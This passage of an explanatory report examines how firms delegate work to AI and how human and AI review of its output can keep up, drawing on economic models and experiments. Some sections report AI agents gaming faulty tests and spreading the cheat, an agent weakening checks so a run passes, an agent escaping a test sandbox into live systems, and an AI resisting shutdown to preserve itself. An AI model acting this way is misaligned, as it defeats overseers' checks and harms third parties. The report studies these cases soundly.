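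A firm should not copy the cut-offs either. In the study, an AI that was 70% sure was good enough to decide only because people got fewer than 70% of such statements right. A clerk with time to open the purchase order might get 99% of invoices right, and the AI would then need to be more than 99% sure to decide alone. The rule also counts only correct answers, as the participants' pay largely did, and nobody lost money when a statement about a football club or a river was wrongly marked true. To apply the rule to payments, a firm would have to weigh the harm of a wrong payment against that of a wrong refusal, which hurts the supplier first.

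### When the AI improves

Whatever cut-offs a firm sets will go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would leave far fewer statements to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. A firm that keeps people involved in similar work would then gain little accuracy and need some other reason to do so, such as wanting somebody who can explain the decision.

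*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes giving the AI authority gradually. The firm takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a method it has already validated, and raises the AI's weight as evidence of its reliability accumulates. The firm does not treat the AI's stated confidence as a reason to trust it. In simulations, this approach did better than five simpler rules when the AI was good, improving or fragile. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that simply pulled decisions back towards the validated method did best.

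Averaging an AI's recommendation with that of a validated method works for quantities, such as how much to invest in a fund or how much stock to order. It doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to pay an invoice, since a firm can't sensibly pay 70% of it. Averaging also makes it harder to say who decided, because the final figure may be one that neither recommended. Somebody still has to choose how cautious the weighting should be, and that person may be the best one to ask when a decision goes wrong.

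### What founders are willing to hand over

Managers do not hand over work simply because they think AI can do it. In a June 2026 working paper, *Delegating to AI*, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups averaging 16 employees. They asked how often AI could handle customer-service enquiries as well as a skilled person, and how likely the founders were to give the work to people, to AI, or to people working with AI. The average likelihood was 42% for people alone, 39% for AI alone and 74% for people with AI.

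The researchers then randomly showed the founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance. Those who saw the optimistic information rated AI's ability about 5 percentage points higher than the others did and were about 4 points more willing to let it work alone. But founders who agreed about what AI could do still differed widely in how much they would delegate to it, and their revised beliefs explained only a minority of the differences.

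The founders' preference for people with AI over AI alone looks cautious compared with the fact-checking results, in which AI alone did slightly better than people who saw its assessments. But the survey did not offer the arrangement that did best at fact-checking, in which AI handles the cases where its confidence is high and people handle the rest. Some founders may have had that in mind. The survey also measured only what founders said they would do about one kind of work, customer service, which depends on more than correct answers.

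Founders also have more to lose than the people in the fact-checking experiment. Most own a large part of their firm, so an AI that insults an important customer costs them money directly, and they can weigh that loss against the wages they would save. They resemble the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, who keeps the gains and pays for the checking. Once a founder hires a customer-service manager, the founder still chooses how much the AI does and keeps the savings, but the manager takes the calls from angry customers.

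## Who checks the AI's work, and can checking keep up?

A manager who will have to answer customers' complaints can try to catch the AI's mistakes before customers do. But an AI agent can produce as much work as the firm will pay for, and she can't read any faster to keep up. The number of errors that reach customers then depends heavily on how much of the work she can review.

### Ten times the output, twenty times the missed errors

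In a hypothetical example, 2% of all items are wrong, and a reviewer can check 36 items a day and finds 60% of the errors in the items she checks.

| | 40 items a day | 400 items a day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items she checks | 90% | 9% |
| Wrong items | 0.8 | 8 |
| Errors she catches | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Errors that get through | 0.37 | 7.57 |

The reviewer works as long and as well as before, so she catches the same number of errors and all the additional ones get through. Output has risen tenfold, but missed errors have risen about twentyfold because each item that leaves the firm is also about twice as likely to be wrong. The AI's error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% to bring missed errors back to 0.37 a day. Even with eleven such reviewers, who could check nearly everything, 3.2 errors a day would still get through.

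She could glance at all 400 items instead of checking 36 properly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Under this formula, the first minutes of a check are the most productive, so glancing at everything is slightly better, with 7.4 missed errors a day instead of 7.6. The 7.4 is probably too low for invoices, because in less than a tenth of the usual time she may not even open the purchase order.

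Telling her where to look helps more. Suppose the AI gives each item a confidence score, and half of the wrong items are among the 36 with the lowest scores. She then catches 2.4 errors a day and misses 5.6, which is still 15 times as many as she missed when the firm handled 40 items.

### When it pays a firm not to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), builds a theory of the whole economy on the difference between producing work and checking it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of thinking as well as people can.) They give each task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify the result is

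w × t / S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and S is the checker's experience, which lets her judge a result without waiting for the truth.

Suppose a checker with experience S = 1 earns $50 an hour. If she takes six minutes to confirm whether an invoice matches its order, verification costs $5. If a new supplier's reliability becomes clear only after 240 working hours, verification costs $12,000. She would not spend all those hours checking, but Catalini and colleagues count them because she is responsible for the outcome until it is known. At the same wage, verification by someone with four times her experience would cost $3,000. Experts usually earn more, though, and if their pay rises faster than their experience, verification by them costs more.

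A firm uses AI for a task if that is cheaper than paying a person, and checks the result if checking costs no more than the firm is willing to spend. These two conditions sort tasks into four groups, and the table gives an example of each.

| | Firm can afford to check | Firm cannot afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | "Safe industrial zone": matching invoices to orders | "Runaway risk zone": choosing a supplier for a five-year contract |
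| A person is cheaper than AI | "Human artisan zone": repairing a conveyor belt | "Pure tacit zone": settling a feud between two departments |

Cheaper computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from right to left. Catalini and colleagues use the term "measurability gap" for the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably check. For example, if a firm has ten kinds of task, can afford to check six, and AI is cheap enough for only four of those six, the gap is minus two and the firm can check everything the AI does. Once AI is cheap enough for nine, including all six that the firm can check, the gap is three, and the AI either does the other three unchecked or doesn't do them.

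Like a manager who checks less, a firm may choose to leave AI work unchecked because others bear much of the harm. Suppose a check costs $6 and prevents $12 of harm on average. If suppliers and customers bear three quarters of that harm, the check saves the firm only $3, so the firm is better off skipping it. Catalini and colleagues add that a firm that checks carefully also helps its competitors, who can copy its tools and learn from the failures it finds. Each firm pays for its own checking but gets only part of the benefit, so all of them check too little. Stricter liability, or insurers who charge more for unchecked work, would raise the amount a firm is willing to spend on checking.

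The theory includes no estimate of how wide the gap is or how fast it is growing. Its prediction that human checking will be the scarce resource is also partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution, not verification, once a computer can perform it, as with running a software test. Verification is then only what people alone can check, and this may shrink as more checks become automatic. They accept that some difficult work, such as a mathematical proof, is easy to check.

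Their argument about experience is harder to dismiss. The payables manager's corrections are good training data for the next invoice agent, so checking well helps automate more of the work she knows. Firms that hire fewer beginners now will also have fewer people able to check later, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". Unless firms pay for practice that produces nothing to sell, S falls and every check costs more.

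### Why a sensible worker might stop doing the work and not check it either

A firm may want the AI's work checked and still not get it, because the effort falls on whoever does the checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass on the AI's work unchecked, or check it and redo whatever he finds wrong. The worker knows how good the AI is and chooses the option that is best for him.

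If the AI gets a task right with probability a, the worker gets it right by hand with probability p, and his checking finds a share φ of the AI's errors, then the chance that checked work is right is

a + (1 − a) × φ × p.

φ rises as he puts more effort into checking, but each additional bit of effort raises it by less. His payoff is b when the task comes out right and −ℓ when it comes out wrong, minus the cost of his effort. The firm gains and loses more than he does from the result, and bears only part of the cost of his effort.

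With Huang and colleagues' illustrative values, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the firm gains 14 and loses 12. The worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand. The example here also assumes that each task done by hand takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1.2 for the worker, and it compares a worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors with one who is ten times better at it.

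| | AI gets 65% right | AI gets 67% right |
|---|---|---|
| Weak checker | Works by hand | Passes on the AI's work unchecked |
| – tasks right | 75% | 67% |
| – firm's payoff | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Strong checker | Checks the AI's work | Checks the AI's work |
| – tasks right | 81% | 82% |
| – firm's payoff | 8.7 | 9.0 |

The weak checker never checks, because even his greatest effort would catch only a sixth of the AI's errors and would take more effort than it is worth to him. He either does the work by hand or leaves it all to the AI. Once the AI gets just over 66% of tasks right, the effort he saves outweighs the additional failures, and he switches from doing everything by hand to handing everything over, so a slightly better AI makes his work much worse. His payoff rises only from 3.3 to 3.4, while the firm loses about a quarter of its payoff. The firm recovers that loss only when the AI gets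 about 74% of tasks right.

In this example, the worker switches suddenly from doing the work to delegating it, but checking fades out gradually. A firm that compared workers who are slightly better or worse at spotting errors would therefore see slight differences in how much they check. But it would get little warning of the switch from watching one worker in the month before he stopped working by hand.

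If the firm blames the weak checker more for failures, raising his loss from 6 to just over 7, he goes back to working by hand rather than checking the AI's work, and the firm gets its old quality at its old speed. A worker whose firm has already multiplied his workload by ten can't go back to working by hand. Huang and colleagues also find that limited time can rule out both manual work and thorough checking, which pushes a worker towards delegating. They find too that paying for verification leads more workers to check, provided the firm can observe the effort. An approval click doesn't show how carefully a worker checked.

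A firm could estimate these quantities from records like those of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone, the AI got 14 right, and the clinician with the AI got 15 right in about a third less time. Under the model, the clinician found roughly 9% of the AI's errors. The example shows how to fit the model to data but doesn't test it, and the clinician's lead when working alone was only two or three cases.

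Lijo reaches a related result by asking how long it is worth checking a draft. If an error takes R minutes to fix when the worker catches it and c minutes when he misses it, checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, that threshold is 0.85%. For any AI error rate above the threshold, a worker who checks for as long as it is worthwhile lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts. When the AI improves, he checks for less time and finishes sooner, but the work is no more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below the threshold.

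These numbers assume that the worker counts all 600 minutes. If somebody else deals with the errors that get through and he counts only 100 minutes, the threshold rises to 5.6%, and he has no reason to check an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. If he counts all 600, he should spend about 4.3 minutes on each item at that error rate, which comes to nearly 29 hours a day for 400 items.

### How well people review AI's work

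In the study closest to the payables department, accounting researchers Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie analysed hundreds of thousands of transaction entries from 79 small and midsize firms using AI accounting software. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants with the software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed ledgers. The software gives each suggestion a confidence rating, and experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the rating was low. According to Stanford GSB, junior staff more often accepted output at face value, even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. Books that are more detailed and close sooner may still contain undetected errors.

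Experiments with doctors can measure errors directly because the researchers know the right answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answers with their sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

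When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time, close to the 60% in the invented example. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a firm can't make review safe just by having its AI attach evidence. The invoice agent, for example, attached a real purchase order from the right supplier to support the $8,400 payment.

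These physicians also had an advantage over most reviewers because they wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's. A payables manager who starts from the AI's recommendation has no answer of her own to compare it with unless she redoes the work.

Training does not stop people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's normal recommendations on six cases. The other half could consult recommendations that included errors the researchers had planted in three of the cases, and they scored 14 points lower on diagnostic accuracy after adjustment.

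Experience helps, as it did in accounting, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Real systems may be wrong less often, which would give readers less practice at disagreeing.

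Time pressure may have less effect on how often people give way to an AI than on how large their errors are when they do. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they crossed a decision threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, and in 38 of those their first judgement had been right. They abandoned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure. Such experiments put moderate pressure on people who know they are being watched, so they do not show what happens when a reviewer has 36 seconds for each item all year.

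Whether a reviewer adds anything depends on the comparison. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Newer studies show larger gains for people using AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

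If AI alone does as well as a person with AI, the person's review is not improving the average decision, though it may still catch the worst ones. If the firm keeps the reviewer so that somebody can explain the decision, she needs time to understand it, and a target for how many items she clears does not give her that time.

AI can also help the reviewer rather than do the work under review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking whether requests for court judgments against absent defendants met the legal requirements. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and saved them time. The reviewer still answers each question but finds the relevant passage sooner, which lowers κ in Lijo's formula. Lijo's model implies that easier checking reduces both missed errors and total time, whereas a more accurate AI mostly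 saves time until it is accurate enough to use without checking.

### Managers as the last check

When a firm does not decide who will check the AI's work, middle managers tend to end up doing it. *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers*, a Harvard Business Review article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes interviews that Julia Shin and Sandra Sucher held in 2026 with 18 partners, managers and junior consultants at two major consulting firms. Juniors said that desk research that used to take days now took 30 minutes. Partners used AI to take on more work and deliver it faster with smaller teams. Managers had to find the errors in the juniors' work, coach them, and learn the tools themselves, while their own delivery targets stayed the same or rose.

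The firms had not set a common standard for AI work, so each manager decided alone when it was good enough for a client. Eighteen interviews at two firms cannot show how common this is or how many errors reached clients, but the pattern matches what Xu and colleagues' model would predict for a firm where validation takes experts' time. In the teams that coped better, leaders temporarily lowered the number of hours staff had to bill to clients, which is one way to make time for checking.

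Review can become a formality when nobody pays for it. IMD's *The looming AI risk* (2026) describes a 2023 ProPublica investigation into the American health insurer Cigna. An algorithm picked out claims in which the diagnosis did not match a list of approved procedures, and the company denied them without anyone reviewing the patients' files. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The algorithm was much simpler than current AI, but better technology alone would not have given the doctors more time or a reason to open the files.

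### Can AI check AI?

The obvious remedy for too few reviewers is to use an AI reviewer, which can look at all 400 items. It helps more when its mistakes differ from those of the AI that did the work and of any other AI reviewers.

Suppose two AI reviewers each examine every item and each miss 40% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, and 1.3 of the day's eight errors get through. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 3.2 get through. For cases in between, the share that both miss is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 28%, or 2.2 errors a day.

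Catalini and colleagues worry that when a firm uses AI to verify AI, it will record more checked work at lower cost but approve errors that both systems are prone to. They assume this effect in their model and do not measure it.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93 because they often missed different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A firm that relies on several AI reviewers should therefore have a person check for missing information, such as a credit note that the supplier never sent.

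False alarms use up the human reviewer's time, but Litvak did not count them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured them by testing an AI checker on published AI papers. The checker found 60% of planted mistakes, and when researchers examined 316 of its flags in other papers, 263 pointed to genuine mistakes. But papers tend to contain several mistakes each, whereas 392 of the 400 items in the example are correct. If an AI checker wrongly flags 5% of those 392, it produces about 20 false alarms a day alongside 4.8 correct flags.

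The reviewer can cover all of these with her 36 checks. If she corrects 80% of the real errors that the AI flags, about four errors a day get through instead of 7.6, with no extra reviewer time. That is still 11 times as many as when the firm handled 40 items. The estimate assumes that the checking AI can detect the first AI's errors. If it is the same model with the same information, it may well match the $8,400 invoice to the same wrong order.

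A reviewer should probably not spend all her time on flagged items. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how US jurisdictions could reduce mistakes in food-assistance payments. When staff review only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reach their target if the AI flags every error it could detect, but only 17 do if it flags 60% of them. When staff also do some ordinary review of unflagged cases, the number falls only from 27 to 25.

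An AI reviewer can also check too little. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI model check drafts that another AI had written from company filings, with nine figures in each. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts. Whoever writes an AI reviewer's instructions therefore decides how much risk to accept, perhaps without noticing.

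Even a reviewer that catches nearly everything may not stop a problem from spreading if AI agents learn from one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could submit correct code and fail, report the test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade. In one of the models tested, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Once a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated.

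Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, far better than any human reviewer in the studies above. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was nearly always labelled as rejected. Agents probably learned from the record how to pass a test that honest code always failed. Warnings from honest agents worked better in some experiments. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

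Most of these experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all of them involved programming. The results also depended heavily on the model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But if invoice agents shared a record in the same way, a habit such as ignoring small price differences could spread from one agent to the rest, and the 2% of wrong items would no longer be independent errors.

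Errors with a common cause are dangerous because their number can rise above eight a day, but they are also easier to find. Suppose all eight of the day's errors have the same cause. A reviewer who checks 36 random items has about a 36% chance of catching at least one on any day, and about an 89% chance over a working week. If she then has the time and the records to trace the cause, she can correct the others too. If she fixes only the invoice she found, she has caught one of the week's 40 errors.

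A firm can also use random checks to learn whether it needs to check at all. Lijo calculates that a firm would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. That would take this reviewer about ten days, and longer if she misses 40% of errors, since some of the drafts she passes will be wrong. The firm would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model or gave it a new kind of work.

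A firm could instead base how much work it gives the AI on how much it can check, as Catalini and colleagues recommend. If it accepts one missed error a day, the reviewer in the example can be responsible for about 71 items, or more with a good AI checker. If the firm gives her 400 and asks her to sign for all of them, she will answer for about seven errors a day in items she never opened.

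## Do managers still feel responsible for work done by AI?

A reviewer who signs off on 400 items but can open only 36 decides how carefully to check those 36. Her firm can't observe how closely she looks, so it depends on her caring how the work turns out. Firms have long given employees reasons to care, but they didn't design those reasons for departments where software does most of the work.

### Why a clerk bothers to check

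Suppose a clerk can save $1.50 worth of effort by not opening the purchase order. Skipping this check raises the chance of a wrong payment by one percentage point, and the firm traces half of its wrong payments to the person who made them. Skipping it therefore adds a one-in-200 chance of getting caught, so checking is worth the effort only if getting caught would cost him more than $300.

Few firms would fine a clerk that much, but they can dismiss him. If the job pays $5,000 a year more than he could earn elsewhere and he expects to stay for four years, losing it costs him $20,000. If one traced mistake in 50 ends in dismissal, each traced mistake costs him $400 on average, so he checks. If he plans to leave in a year, the average is only $100, and he doesn't check. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that firms may pay more than the going rate so that workers have more to lose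 from dismissal. His reputation matters too, since the next employer may ask the finance director what he was like. Most clerks don't do this arithmetic, and many check because they would be ashamed not to.

Making care worthwhile is harder when several people produce one result. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied a team whose employer sees its output but not how hard each member worked. Suppose four people prepare a budget. Each person's full care adds $100 to its value and costs that person $50 in effort, and each additional bit of care is more tiring than the last. If they share the value equally, each keeps only $25 of that $100. Each therefore takes only a quarter of full care, and the budget is worth $100 instead of $400.

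Holmström proved that no other way of sharing out the whole value solves the problem. A team member takes full care only if he gains everything his care adds, and four people can't each keep the whole of the same dollar. The team needs an outsider who keeps the money when the result falls short. If the owner pays each member $100 when the budget is worth the full $400 and nothing otherwise, a member who slacks saves at most $50 of effort and loses $100. (This works less well when bad luck can also spoil the budget.)

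Now suppose AI agents replace three of the four. They take no share of the bonus, so the firm can let the remaining person gain the full value of his own care, which gives him four times as much reason to be careful. By this reasoning, a manager working with AI agents should feel more responsible than one working with colleagues. But if he and his boss treat the agents as partly to blame for a bad budget, he carries less of the blame and again has less reason to be careful. Blaming an agent is also easier than blaming a colleague, who would object and produce evidence. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) similarly suggests that handing work to an AI is less awkward because there is no relationship or social standing to protect.

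### Repairing an AI agent instead of punishing it

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but either change might hide a real fault. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk their career. The agent might predict just as well that the shortcut will hide a problem, but it has no career to lose, and the consequences fall on the people and institutions responsible for it.

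Those people can still do something after an error. The payables firm has four main options.

| What the firm can do | How it could help with the $8,400 payment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the agent's instructions, or get the supplier to retrain it | Stops it matching invoices to larger orders from the same supplier | Prevents only errors that somebody has thought of |
| Restrict what it may do alone | Sends invoices above $5,000 to a person for a full check | Gives more work to a manager who is already short of time |
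| Replace it with another model | May match invoices better | Makes mistakes the firm doesn't know about yet |
| Make a claim against the supplier | Might recover the $3,600 | Could easily cost more than $3,600 |

Repairing an AI agent changes every copy at once, whereas a firm that dismisses a careless clerk has to hire and train another, who may be careless too. But a repair doesn't make the agent watch for mistakes nobody has foreseen, the way fear of dismissal makes a clerk watch for them. The supplier, however, can lose customers, so it may take more care with the next version.

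An AI agent may need less deterring than a clerk. Sanctions exist partly because clerks want things their employer doesn't, such as finishing early. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, although they may still pursue the wrong goal because of faulty training. The researchers expect this to change once agents act for many different parties, as when a supplier's agent negotiates with the firm's.

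Developers might try to build AI systems that fear consequences. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts it would be safe, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its defects or resist being shut down. Frightened clerks also hide mistakes, but a firm can usually still dismiss them. Some lawyers have proposed making AI a legal person, but that alone would not give it anything it minded losing.

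### The owner as the answer

A reasonable reply is that machines have never needed to be accountable, because the people who make and use weighing scales, autopilots and pacemakers answer for what goes wrong. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right and does not want to move blame from the owner to the machine. But the owner's accountability affects an AI agent's action only if it leads the owner to set limits and keep records beforehand.

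In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an AI agent could exploit software flaws when the agent escaped the test environment through an unknown vulnerability. It then broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent had taken over several days. No person had directed these actions individually, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore objects to saying that the model "went rogue", since it kept pursuing the goal that people had given it.

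A weighing scale also differs from an AI agent in that its owner knows roughly how it fails and tests it once a year, whereas the payables manager can't list the ways the agent might misread an invoice. The reply therefore works only if somebody in the firm feels responsible enough to keep looking for ways the agent can fail.

### An experiment with Alex and ALEX-3

Before testing whether calling AI an employee makes managers check its work less, Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources. Of these, 31% said their leadership described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or on a chart of who does which work.

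About a week later, 857 of them returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors, which were budgets for finance managers and job descriptions for the others. Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they said about who had drafted them:

- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using (261 managers);
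- ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the organisation chart (274);
- Alex, a human employee with the same six months and the same place on the chart (278).

The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines the share of a manager's flags that were real errors with the share of all errors that she flagged. If a manager flags 10 things in documents with 20 errors and 7 of her flags are right, these shares are 70% and 35%. Her F1 score is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.47.

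Across all managers, the label made almost no difference. The average score was 0.48 with the AI tool, and the scores for ALEX-3 and Alex were within 0.003 of it. The margin of error rules out an average fall of more than about 0.04 for the AI employee. The label had no significant effect on requests for further review or on the share of accountability managers assigned to themselves. Some managers missed the label, which would tend to hide any effect. Only about three quarters of those in the AI tool and human groups later correctly said who had drafted the documents.

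### Where the label mattered

The results differed among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their charts. The next table gives this subgroup's averages for the AI tool and the estimated effects of the other two labels. Managers assigned accountability by dividing 100 points among themselves, their team, the AI system, leadership and others.

| Managers in firms with AI agents on the chart | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
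|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Accountability they gave themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Accountability they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% | – |

In this subgroup, the AI employee label led managers to catch fewer errors, pass more work on and accept less of the blame. But when Wiles and colleagues asked how much decision authority an assistant like this one should have, the label made no significant difference to managers' answers, with or without AI agents on the chart.

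Wiles explained in The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, that managers tend to think a human subordinate's mistake is "on me" and also feel responsible for what they produce with a tool. But they may see an AI employee's mistake as a matter for the technology team or for the executives who wanted AI employees. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* adds that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin, whose errors lead to the question "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

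How managers divided accountability only partly fits this explanation. In firms without AI agents on the org chart, managers gave themselves 62% of the accountability when they had used an AI tool and 56% when Alex, a human subordinate, had drafted the documents. With Alex, they gave another 35% to their team, which presumably included him. So managers also pass some responsibility to a human subordinate, but he, unlike an AI, can lose a bonus over it.

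The label may not explain the whole difference. Managers in the tool group read that they had used the tool themselves, which brings them closer to being the author, while the others read that somebody else had done the drafting. ALEX-3 had also spent six uneventful months on the team, which is a reason to check its work less, whereas the tool was new. The comparison with Alex avoids both problems, and the difference between firms with and without AI agents on their charts remains in that comparison.

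### About 60 managers for each label

The draft does not state how many managers were in the subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in firms with AI agents on their charts, as in the survey, the subgroup had about 187 managers, or 62 for each label. The 22-point rise in requests for further review would then amount to about 14 people. The F1 score exists only for the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents, which leaves about 55 for each label.

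Estimates from groups this small are imprecise. Wiles and colleagues estimate that the AI employee label lowered the F1 score by 8.4 points more in firms with AI agents on the chart than in other firms, with a standard error of 3.9. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from less than one point to 16 points. If the true difference were half the estimate, 4.2 points, an experiment this precise would find a statistically significant effect only about one time in five, and only when it overestimated the difference as at least 7.6 points. Any real effect may well be smaller than the published estimate.

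The evidence for the rise in requests for review is stronger. The estimated difference between the two kinds of firm is 25 points, with an interval from about 8 to 42. The shift in accountability is the weakest result because it is significant only at the 10% level, yet the explanation depends on it.

Researchers who compare many subgroups will find a striking difference in some of them by chance, so it matters whether they chose this one in advance. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's public registration, gives a planned sample of about 260 managers per label and lists the main outcomes. It does not mention the charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. However, the researchers asked about the charts before the experiment, so the labels could not have affected the answers, and they had a theory for why charts should matter. They also divided managers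 by how often they used AI, by industry and by firm size, and none of these divisions produced the same pattern.

The firms themselves decided whether to put AI agents on their organizational charts. Those that did were larger on average, and 43% of their managers were in the lowest of the three ranks surveyed, compared with 30% elsewhere. Their leaders were also about twice as likely to present AI as a teammate. The experiment therefore shows how the label affects managers in such firms, and a firm that newly adds an agent to its chart may see no change. Oddly, 66% of managers in these firms had said that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of the others.

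### Is it 16% or 18%?

The main result has been reported as both a 16% and an 18% drop, and both figures come from the subgroup. The F1 score fell by 0.069 from 0.44, which is the 16% drop. HCAMag gives the same percentage for a July 2026 version of the paper, newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) reports that managers caught 18% fewer errors. This probably refers to the share of errors caught, which fell by 7.1 percentage points from 37%, or about 19%. The difference may come from a slightly different calculation.

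Whichever percentage is used, it applies only to managers with AI agents on their organization charts. For managers in general, the experiment found no difference. BCG, whose researchers co-wrote the study, leaves out this limit when it attributes the 18% to managers who reviewed an AI employee's work. Korn Ferry does the same in *The New Excuse*, writing that managers are 16% worse at spotting AI agents' mistakes.

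Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that participants with an AI employee were 7% more concerned that AI would replace them. But in the March draft, calling AI an employee had no significant effect on job insecurity. In the survey, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee were more worried about their jobs, but those leaders may also have been the ones planning to cut jobs.

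### Passing the work on

Wiles and colleagues interpret the extra requests for review as a way to avoid responsibility. Matthew Kropp, a co-author, told Rogelberg that in a real organisation this would mean "passing the buck" and making work for somebody else. But the rules of the experiment allow a more charitable interpretation.

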